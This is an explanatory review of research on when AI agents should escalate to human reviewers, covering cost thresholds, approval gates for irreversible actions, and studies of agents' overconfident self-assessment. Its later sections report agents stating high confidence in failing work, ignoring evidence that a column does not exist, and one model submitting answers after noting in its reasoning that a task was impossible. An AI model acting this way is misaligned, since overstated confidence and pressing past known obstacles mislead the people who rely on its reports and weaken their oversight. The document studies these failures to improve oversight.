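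Mozannar and Sontag show that, if all errors are equally bad and asking the expert has no downside, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. They argue for training the model and the deferral decision together, rather than estimating both probabilities and comparing them. The training uses past cases that include the expert's answers, and "defer" is one more output the model can choose. A model of limited capacity can then concentrate on the cases that the expert gets wrong. If the shop's supervisors judge photos well but often miss repeat claimants, the model should become good at spotting repeat claimants, even if it gets worse at judging photos. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later work that extends the approach to several experts, to experts who vary, and to controlling how much work each expert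 receives.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

Let *r* be the probability that the reviewer is right. Escalating now costs *c_l* for the review plus (1 − *r*) × *c_w* for the reviewer's own mistakes, so the agent should escalate when

*p* < *r* − *c_l*/*c_w*

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses the same structure, a weighted penalty for the expert's error plus a fixed penalty for consulting the expert.

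If the shop's supervisor is right 90% of the time, the threshold for the jug drops from 75% to 65%, so the agent should now settle the 70% claim itself instead of escalating it. Acting still costs $6, but escalating now costs $7, which is $5 for the review plus $2 for the chance that the supervisor gets it wrong.

A shop that uses one figure for *r* will misjudge many claims. A supervisor who can phone the customer may be right far more often than the agent about a missing parcel, but no more often about a blurred photo. *r* also falls when reviewers have too many cases to examine properly.

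### Actions too costly to leave to confidence

Suppose the agent can also delete a database, and a wrong deletion would cost $100,000. If a review costs $5 and the reviewer is perfect, the threshold for acting without review is 99.995% accuracy, or one mistake in 20,000 deletions. To show with 95% confidence that an agent is this reliable, a company would need about 60,000 comparable deletions without an error. No available confidence estimate is supported by that kind of evidence. Mistakes by an agent that is right 99% of the time would cost the company an average of $1,000 per deletion, 200 times the price of a review.

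This argument holds even if the reviewer sometimes makes mistakes. For a reviewer who is right 99% of the time, the second formula gives a threshold of just under 99%, but only because it assumes that the reviewer decides afresh in the agent's place, where the reviewer's own mistakes would be very damaging. A reviewer who can only allow or stop a proposed deletion lets damage through only if the agent is wrong and the reviewer misses it. Even if the reviewer misses 25% of the agent's errors, the threshold is about 99.993%, leaving aside the harm from stopping correct deletions. Nobody could verify that an agent's confidence should be above that threshold, so a company may as well require a review for every such deletion.

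This is an argument for rules based on the type of action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines them with the confidence rule in a policy under which an agent escalates if its probability of success is below a threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if it would exceed a spending limit. People write the list before the agent starts work, and it serves as a rough record of *c_w*. If deletion is on the list, the agent has to ask before deleting anything, even when it is wrongly certain that it should.

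Many actions are harder to sort in advance. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system whose developers mark each action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling a page never does. Clicking a button can have many different effects, so it is marked "maybe", and a second model judges whether each click needs approval.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies actions by impact as well as reversibility. Under its scheme, software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. A company needs both measures because an action's impact doesn't always match how hard it is to reverse. An agent may be unable to recover a $1 payment, but the loss is trivial. A wrong price across a shop's website is easy to correct, but it could lose the shop a lot of money before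 someone does.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for reversing an action exactly: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. PocketOS could not meet the first condition because the delete command also removed its backups. A message to a customer fails the third once the customer reads it. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes, with 333 in the safest class and 115 in the least reversible one. Their software also puts any tool it does not recognise in the least reversible class.

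#### What such rules cost

Rules that require approval for certain types of action produce many prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied theirs to recorded test runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. In 1,209 runs that involved no attack, their rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, about 1.6 per run. A much cruder rule would have triggered 1,895, so the detailed classification didn't reduce interruptions. It did better on attacks, catching the harmful action in all 29 runs where the researchers could identify one, compared with 18 for the cruder rule. All 11 additional catches came from treating web visits as a possible way for data to leak. Because these were recordings, they can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions.

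The classes also depend on human judgement. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system. The reviewed rating matched the draft in 75 cases and was higher in 67. Some of the disagreement was over whether to count the possibility that an outsider had noticed a change. Sufi is one of the scheme's two authors, so this review is weak evidence of how far independent reviewers would agree.

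An action marked as reversible may not be. In another experiment, Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after an agent had edited it. This brought back the original text but erased changes that a colleague had made in the meantime. The documented way to undo a commit in Git, a system that stores versions of code, failed to restore a merge that had been in progress.

Someone also has to maintain the rules. *POLAR* (2026) presents a gate that blocks an agent's call if a catalogue lists no acceptable way to reverse it. In a simulated airline, the gate raised average scores for four of six agents. But people have to write the catalogue by hand and extend it for every new set of tools. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes fixed rules as fast, cheap and easy to audit, but precise only on the threats their designers had in mind. Broad categories will trigger prompts for harmless actions, while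 narrow ones take more work to keep up to date.

### The thresholds that models apply

A confidence threshold is still practical for a $20 refund if the model applies it. DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on recorded decisions and outcomes. The models had to predict whether guests kept or cancelled hotel bookings, whether a lender approved loan applications, whether crowd-workers labelled Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. The researchers ran a fifth task, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, as a separate check.

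Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction. It usually received an accuracy signal, such as a note that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. In the second turn, the model saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. To estimate how reliable a prediction had to be before each model would act on it, DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to the model's escalation rates across different accuracy signals. They took the accuracy at which it escalated half the time as its implicit threshold.

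These thresholds ran from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Under the cost rule, a 53% threshold is right if a mistake costs about twice as much as a review, and Llama 4 Maverick's 92% is right if a mistake costs about 12 times as much. A threshold over 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% escalation even at 100% accuracy. The values are rough because some models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased, which a straight line cannot capture.

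Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano had a threshold of 91%, higher than that of the larger GPT-5-mini. In the Qwen3.5 family, the small model had the lower threshold, at 56% compared with 81% for the large one. If the refund shop replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions, it could start making many more unreviewed payments without anyone having decided to take that risk.

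DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy signal, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. If a model escalated as often as it had with an 85% signal, they took 85% as its estimate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. On average, GPT-5-mini's estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one about toxic comments. The method assumes that a model applies the same threshold with and without the signal, which the experiment can't confirm.

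The researchers also tried to correct two models' thresholds. They told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold, and gave them more room to reason before answering. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating, with the accuracy signal present throughout.

| Change to the test | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
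|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning without stated costs made the model's predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, and the two effects cancelled out. The reasoning runs used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 in the other runs.

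In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models responded even less to stated penalties when they had no accuracy signal. The models could answer a question or abstain, and the penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. At 100 times the reward, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, even when the researchers told them to use their confidence to decide. On a set of very hard questions, all ten models scored better when the researchers applied the threshold for them, using each model's stated confidence. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for never answering.

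Models do make some use of their confidence. In the four models that *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined, stated confidence helped predict when the model would abstain. But a model can abstain more often on questions it is less confident about and still ignore how serious a mistake would be.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour, had the largest effect in DiSorbo and Ju's study. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost of a mistake and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on the film task, which was not in its training data.

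That result depends on the accuracy signal. Without it, the model made up an accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and the share of right choices fell to about 84%. Even that share overstates the model's ability, because when a mistake costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, and any guess in that range leads to escalation, which is usually right. When a mistake cost four times as much, the invented figure often fell on the wrong side of the 75% threshold, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. Its arithmetic was still correct, since the training had taught it to apply the cost rule but not to estimate *p*.

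Rewards have the same limitation. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule under which a model benefits from answering only if its chance of being right exceeds a requested threshold. The paper notes that this incentive doesn't ensure the model can estimate that chance accurately.

A company can instead estimate *p* with separate software. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. They trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a language model's label was correct, based on the language model's probabilities for possible labels, its stated confidence and whether it had called the case inconclusive. They set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a mistake, so escalation saves money only if more than about 64% of the escalated labels are wrong.

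For GPT-4o-mini on one set of texts, Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $127 with no escalation, $132 with the best simple confidence signal and $38 with their trained predictor. These figures overstate the saving because the cost formula counts each prevented mistake twice, first by leaving it out of the total and then by subtracting its cost. Under that formula, a system that escalated every error and nothing else would have a negative cost. If we count only reviews and uncaught mistakes, the reported results imply a cost of about $219 for the simple signal and $123 for the trained predictor. The predictor is still much better than the simple signal, but it barely improves on never escalating, because reviews are so expensive here that even a fairly good estimate of *p* can save little.

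### Deciding partway through a task

The cost rule covers a single choice made at one moment. An agent in the middle of a task has a third option, which is to keep working and decide later with more information. Choosing when to stop and decide is an optimal-stopping problem.

In the milk jug example with a perfect reviewer, an agent that is 70% likely to be right has an expected cost of $6 if it acts and $5 if it escalates. It could also ask for a second photo, which costs 50 cents. Half the time, the photo raises its chance of being right to 90%, and it pays the claim at an expected cost of $2. The other half of the time, the photo lowers the chance to 50%, and it escalates for $5. The average cost is $3.50 plus 50 cents for the photo, or $4, so asking for the photo is the best choice. The agent's expected chance of being right is still 70%, but the photo helps it identify which claims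 need a review. If the photo cost $2, the agent should escalate immediately.

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) works out the threshold for a small model that can hand a task to a larger one at any point while writing its answer. With the larger model as the reviewer, the threshold at the last step is *r* − *c_l*/*c_w*, where *r* is the larger model's chance of success, *c_l* is the cost of handing over and *c_w* is the cost of a mistake. At earlier steps, the cost of the remaining steps raises the threshold, because a run that is going to fail wastes money, while the chance of learning more lowers it. Shaikh finds the best threshold for each step by calculating backwards from the last one.

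In one 40-step simulation where gathering more evidence carried only a small penalty, the best threshold stayed between 2% and 8% until it jumped to 75% at the end. A simpler rule that ignored future evidence handed over 62% of tasks at the first step. It got 93.4% of answers right, compared with 96.0% for the optimal rule, and incurred a higher overall penalty. The simulation assumes that each step provides independent evidence about success, which Shaikh acknowledges is false for real models.

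Confident errors also undermined the method in the simulation. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing runs produce the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model escalated less often because those runs looked safe. This would be a serious weakness in agents that are overconfident on long tasks.

Shaikh's test on real models was small, with one pair of Qwen2.5 coding models, 257 programming tasks and a single run. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone, and the large one solved 80.9%. When the small model handed a task to the large one as soon as its estimated chance of success fell below 50%, the pair solved 74.7%. It handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through. The pair produced about as much text as the small model working alone, because the small model abandoned failing attempts early. But this comparison counts text from both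 models equally, although the large one has more than four times as many parameters and costs more to run. The test also used the same threshold at every step, so it provides no evidence on whether the optimal-stopping schedule would do better.

Shaikh's model leaves out the delay in handing a decision to a person, who may be away and needs time to read what the agent has done, whereas a larger model can start at once. It also assumes that only a wrong final answer causes harm, but an agent that calls tools can do damage partway through a task. The agent's last chance to escalate therefore comes just before its first irreversible call.

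## Do agents know when they are likely to be wrong?

The cost rule needs an estimate of the agent's chance of being right, and the obvious way to get one is to ask the model how confident it is. Bachar and colleagues' predictor also used the probabilities that a model assigned to possible labels, but these aren't available for every model. According to *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), the interface to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, rejects requests for them, leaving only the model's stated confidence.

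Agents' stated confidence is often too high. A company can correct for that if it has records of how earlier decisions turned out, but it can do little if the agent is about as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

### Calibration and discrimination in ten claims

Suppose the shop's agent is about to pay ten of the $20 milk-jug claims, and only six of them are valid. If a review costs $5 and the reviewer makes no mistakes, the escalation threshold is again 75%.

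Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated agent states 60% confidence in its decisions, 60% of them turn out to be right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Researchers often measure miscalibration as expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, where 0 is perfect.

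Discrimination is how well the score ranks right decisions above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Confidence the agent states | Calibration error | AUROC | Cost using the stated figures | Cost after correction |
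|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every claim | 0 | 0.5 | $50 | $50 |
| 90% on every claim | 0.30 | 0.5 | $80 | $50 |
| 95% on the six valid claims, 85% on the other four | 0.37 | 1 | $80 | $20 |

An agent that states 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, but the shop still has to review all ten claims because the score doesn't separate valid claims from bad ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any constant guess at the average success rate. An agent that states 90% every time pays all ten claims and loses $80 on the four bad ones. The shop could learn from its records that 90% means 60%, but correcting for this would only reduce the cost to $50.

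The agent that states either 95% or 85% confidence has the worst calibration error in the table, and it starts by paying every claim. But the shop's records would show that the claims at 95% were valid and those at 85% were not. It could then pay the six at 95% and review the four at 85%, for $20.

In practice the shop would need far more than ten claims to work out the correction, and future claims would have to resemble past ones. It would also have to repeat the work whenever it changed models, because stated confidence and the implicit threshold for acting both vary from model to model.

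### Predicted and actual success on 100 programming tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how well coding agents predict success. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. Automated tests determined whether each proposed code change worked.

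A second agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success before and after the work. It could read the code but not run the tests. For the first estimate, it had only the task description and the existing code. For the second, it also had the finished patch. The table's average predictions from before the work come from adding the reported overconfidence to the actual success rate.

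| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident, and their confidence only weakly distinguished right from wrong answers. For predictions made after the work, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC is 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. Both intervals include 0.5, the value expected from chance. A company could correct the average prediction, but the result would be close to the agent that states 60% on every claim.

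A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions may be poorly calibrated when it reviews finished patches. Claude Opus 4.5 had a calibration error of 0.37 on patch review, compared with 0.141 on the questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). The two tests also differed in difficulty, since the model answered about 75% of the *ConfidenceBench* questions correctly.

Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better for all three models, although they used less information. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the reviewer more confident and leads it to give less weight to how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the right setting name without outside documentation.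 The reviewing agent saw the patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

A reviewing agent may also struggle to judge whether an analysis is reliable. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent examined other agents' data analyses and predicted how often a repeat would give a more positive answer. The correlation between its predictions and the actual frequency was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when there was no effect, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

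#### Falling confidence during a task

A company might instead monitor an agent's confidence as it works and alert a person when it drops. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates of the chance of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each task. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37%, then to 17%, below its actual success rate. GPT's fell from 67% to 63%, then to 47%.

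These drops were of little use for predicting the outcome, because confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failing runs. Claude's fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failing ones. An alarm based on falling confidence would have interrupted good and bad runs alike. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the later two.

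*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents' early confidence estimates were poor predictors of success on long web-browsing tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of runs succeeded. The estimates became much more predictive towards the end, which may be too late for an agent that has already made irreversible tool calls.

### Asking a reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also changed the instructions for the agent that reviewed finished patches. They told it to search for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving its estimate, instead of asking it whether the patch was correct. Across the three models, the share of failing patches that received a confident approval (an estimate of at least 70%) fell from 72% to 45%.

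One failed patch was supposed to make a library website show an extra book identifier. The ordinary reviewer found the one-line change plausible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the result.

The three models succeeded on 28% of tasks on average, so 72 of every 100 patches were faulty. (It is a coincidence that ordinary reviewers also approved 72% of the faulty ones.) Suppose a company automatically accepts every patch with an estimate of at least 70%:

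- With ordinary review, it accepts about 52 of the 72 faulty patches.
- With bug-finding review, it accepts about 32 of them.

Even if the reviewer also approved all 28 working patches, only 28 of the 60 accepted patches would work, or 47%. With ordinary review, the best possible figure is 28 out of 80, or 35%. In both cases, most of the patches the company accepted without human review would be faulty.

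Still, the new instructions are cheap. A bug-finding review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one. For every 100 patches, the company would pay $29 more and avoid about 20 confident approvals of faulty code, which is roughly $1.50 per approval avoided.

Simple recalibration gave GPT a lower calibration error than the new instructions did. Looking for bugs lowered its estimates by about 11 points on working patches and 12 points on failing ones, so it became less confident without getting better at telling them apart. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts estimates into success rates, on the ordinary reviewer's estimates. The calibration error was then 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding reviewer. They don't say whether they fitted and tested the curve on separate tasks, and 0.01 would be much less impressive if they used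 the same ones. Recalibration also leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so GPT's AUROC would still be 0.58.

Gemini and Claude may have benefited more. Their estimates fell by 18 and 16 points on failing patches but by only 5 and 8 points on working ones, and their AUROC rose to 0.57 and 0.64. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Agreement between models was a poor substitute for a reliable score. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When instructed to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right. A company that accepted work whenever three models agreed would often accept a shared error.

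### Results on newer models

The models in that study date from late 2025, and their developers have since released several successors. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve more recent agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on questions about how land changed over four decades. The agents had to analyse raw satellite data with code and state their confidence in each answer. The six most accurate had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.85, well above those on the programming tasks.

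Part of the improvement may come from the mix of questions. The six leading models were right in all three attempts on 92% of questions they could answer by calculating directly from the data, but on only 61% of those that required mapping something from images. An agent can get a good AUROC on such a mix just by being less confident on the mapping questions. SWE-bench Pro has fewer easy distinctions like this because most of its tasks are hard. A fair comparison would give the newer models the same 100 programming tasks.

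Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a large gap between calibration and discrimination in ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. They asked it to choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average estimate of its chance of success was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%.

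The agent's confidence estimates had an AUROC of 0.71, a rough figure because it solved only nine problems. It solved four of the 17 problems that it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use these estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not as probabilities, because the agent solved fewer than one in four of the top group when its estimates implied at least three in four.

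GPT-5.6 Sol gave less useful confidence scores in a small test of financial research reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026). When agents had only the relevant documents, the model stated at least 90% confidence on all 123 answers, although 21 were wrong, so reviewing only answers below 90% would have caught none of the errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 also stated at least 90% on most answers, but about 95% of those were right, close to its average confidence in that group. The test had 41 questions, which each model answered three times. Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, so the true gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy may be smaller.

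Not all models are overconfident on hard problems. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could identify the author of a text, which is a guessing task rather than agent work. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time and stated an average confidence of 14.9%. Gemini 4 Argon was right 14.8% of the time but stated 22.3%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time but stated 43%.

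In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked agents that work through a computer's command line to predict their chance of success before starting. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on another. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

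GLM-5.2's gaps between predicted and actual success on the easier benchmark are much smaller than those on SWE-bench Pro, but it also had less room for overconfidence. It succeeded in about 73% of single attempts, so its average prediction could not have been more than about 27 points too high.

### How tools change confidence

A model's confidence can change when it uses a tool, even if the tool doesn't help it find the right answer. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference, compared three versions of the small model Qwen2.5-3B. One answered without tools, another had instructions for using a tool, and a third was also trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to use the tool well. The table gives each version's average confidence on questions that all three answered wrongly.

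| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Web search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Web search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | Code interpreter | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | Code interpreter | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | Code interpreter | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

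Web search raised confidence in wrong answers, while a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats having searched as if it had checked its answer. The refund agent's order lookup is more like a search, because it will return the wrong customer's order without any sign of a problem.

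The explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested search only on factual questions and code only on maths, so the type of question may account for some of the difference. The model also remained overconfident when it ran code, with an average confidence of at least 86.8% in its wrong answers.

#### Training for better confidence

Xuan and colleagues then trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with rewards that depended on both correctness and stated confidence *q*. A simple reward of this kind gives 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. Any answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0, so a model can avoid penalties by giving bad answers and stating 0% confidence in them. With this reward, the smallest model's calibration error on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%.

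Their own reward keeps right and wrong answers apart:

- right answer: 1 + *β*₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²)
- wrong answer: −*β*₂*q*²

The positive constants *β*₁ and *β*₂ control how strongly confidence affects the score. Right answers score at least 1 and wrong answers at most 0. The smallest model's accuracy on the same questions rose to 45.5%, its calibration error fell to 0.303 and its AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.699. On factual questions from a set not used in training, its calibration error fell from 0.610 to 0.192.

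Recalibrating the scores afterward could not have produced that rise in AUROC, because it doesn't change their order. But a calibration error of 0.303 is still large, and the study covered only small models and tasks with short, checkable answers. Training a refund agent this way would require a similar record of which past decisions were right.

### Where the overconfidence comes from

One proposed cause of overconfidence is training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they choose. If they tend to prefer answers that sound certain, the model will learn to sound certain whether or not it is right. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites two earlier studies to support its claim that calibration can worsen after reinforcement learning. This is only indirect evidence, because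 the claim is about reinforcement learning in general rather than training on human preferences. Preference training is also standard across the industry, so it can't by itself explain why some models are much more overconfident than others.

Another proposed cause is scoring that rewards guessing. Suppose training gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting doubt earns nothing, so the model learns to guess. Xuan and colleagues cite work by Damani and others that found this kind of reward can harm calibration. The scoring doesn't penalise high stated confidence, though it doesn't directly reward it.

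Xuan and colleagues provide more direct evidence on this cause. Their search agent, trained with a reward for matching the correct answer, was about 5 points more confident in its wrong answers than the version that had only instructions. When they changed the reward to include confidence, calibration improved in all three models, which suggests that the reward matters, at least in small models. But reinforcement learning with a code interpreter lowered confidence in wrong answers, so this kind of training doesn't always make overconfidence worse.

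*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents tend to justify an action once they have chosen it. This fits with Gemini and Claude improving when they were instructed to find bugs. But it can't be the main cause of the overconfidence in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, because the models were about as overconfident before they started work, when they had no patch to justify. Gemini's average estimate at that point was 99%.

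A model might also favour its own work. Kaddour and colleagues checked this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini review each other's patches. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, by 19 points. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

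## Do agents stop and ask when they should?

An agent can often tell that it needs a person without estimating its chance of success. It may lack information that a question would supply, as when a customer of the online shop asks for a refund on "the blue one" after buying two blue mugs at different prices. Or it may meet an obstacle that only outside help can clear, as when the payment system rejects its login. Agents handle both situations badly. They often fail to notice that information is missing, and many carry on past an obstacle even though they nearly always come across clear evidence of it.

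### Tasks with planted gaps

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks that leading models could usually solve and planted 1,131 gaps in them, three to five per task. Half the tasks involve changing the code of a large program, and the other half involve answering a question by writing a database query in SQL.

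In 42% of the gaps, a necessary value is missing. For example, one question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request to filter for countries in the Middle East, a region that users would define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

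The agent could ask a simulated colleague, a second language model that had the answers. If a question targeted a specific gap, the colleague supplied the missing information. Otherwise it replied only "irrelevant question". Trinh's team kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking, so guessing rarely worked.

Agents can find most of the gaps only after they start working. A request to filter schools by their "overall" rating looks clear until the agent opens the database and finds seven similar rating columns. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases. It uncovered 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. An agent that asks all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of the gaps.

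#### Scoring the questions

An agent can fail by asking too little or too much, so the benchmark combines two measures:

- precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked
- recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps in the task
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 combines recall and precision, and it stays low if either is low. For example, an agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, of which only four are relevant, has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

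An agent that asks two questions, both relevant, scores 57%, although it leaves three gaps open. Which agent did better depends on costs that the score leaves out. If a question takes $1 of someone's time and an unresolved gap costs $100, the agent that asks 50 questions costs $150 and the agent that asks two costs $302. Ask-F1 is useful for comparing models, but a company would still need the cost rule to decide how many questions it wants an agent to ask.

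#### What the models did

In the table, success means that at least one of three attempts was right.

| Tasks | Model | Success with full information | Success when it must decide whether to ask | Gaps resolved | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
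| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The drop in success is steep partly because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. An agent that resolves each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, would resolve all four in only about 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 39.3% of database tasks, roughly what its rate of finding gaps would predict. The success rates understate the models' ability to ask, since the better ones found more than half the gaps in the databases.

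The models failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom asked questions. On database tasks, which contained about four gaps each, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 1.0 questions per task and GPT-5.4 averaged 1.7. Their failures usually came from a false belief they never questioned. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote a query using a column for economic resilience after reading that the column did not exist in the live database.

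Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, most of them too broad or irrelevant. The colleague's answers still helped it get as far as running the decisive query. Without them, it explored the database but never ran that query in 28 of its 50 tool-use failures. This happened in only three of 17 failures when it had the answers, and most of the rest were wrong queries. The answers brought no such benefit on the software tasks.

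Claude Opus 4.6 noticed problems more reliably than it acted on them. It sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a database task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues report this in 45% of one class of its failures, but that class has only 20 runs, all from a condition in which the agent had no way to ask. When it could ask, the figure was 40%, also from 20 runs. A language model classified all these failures, so the differences between model families are more reliable than the exact percentages.

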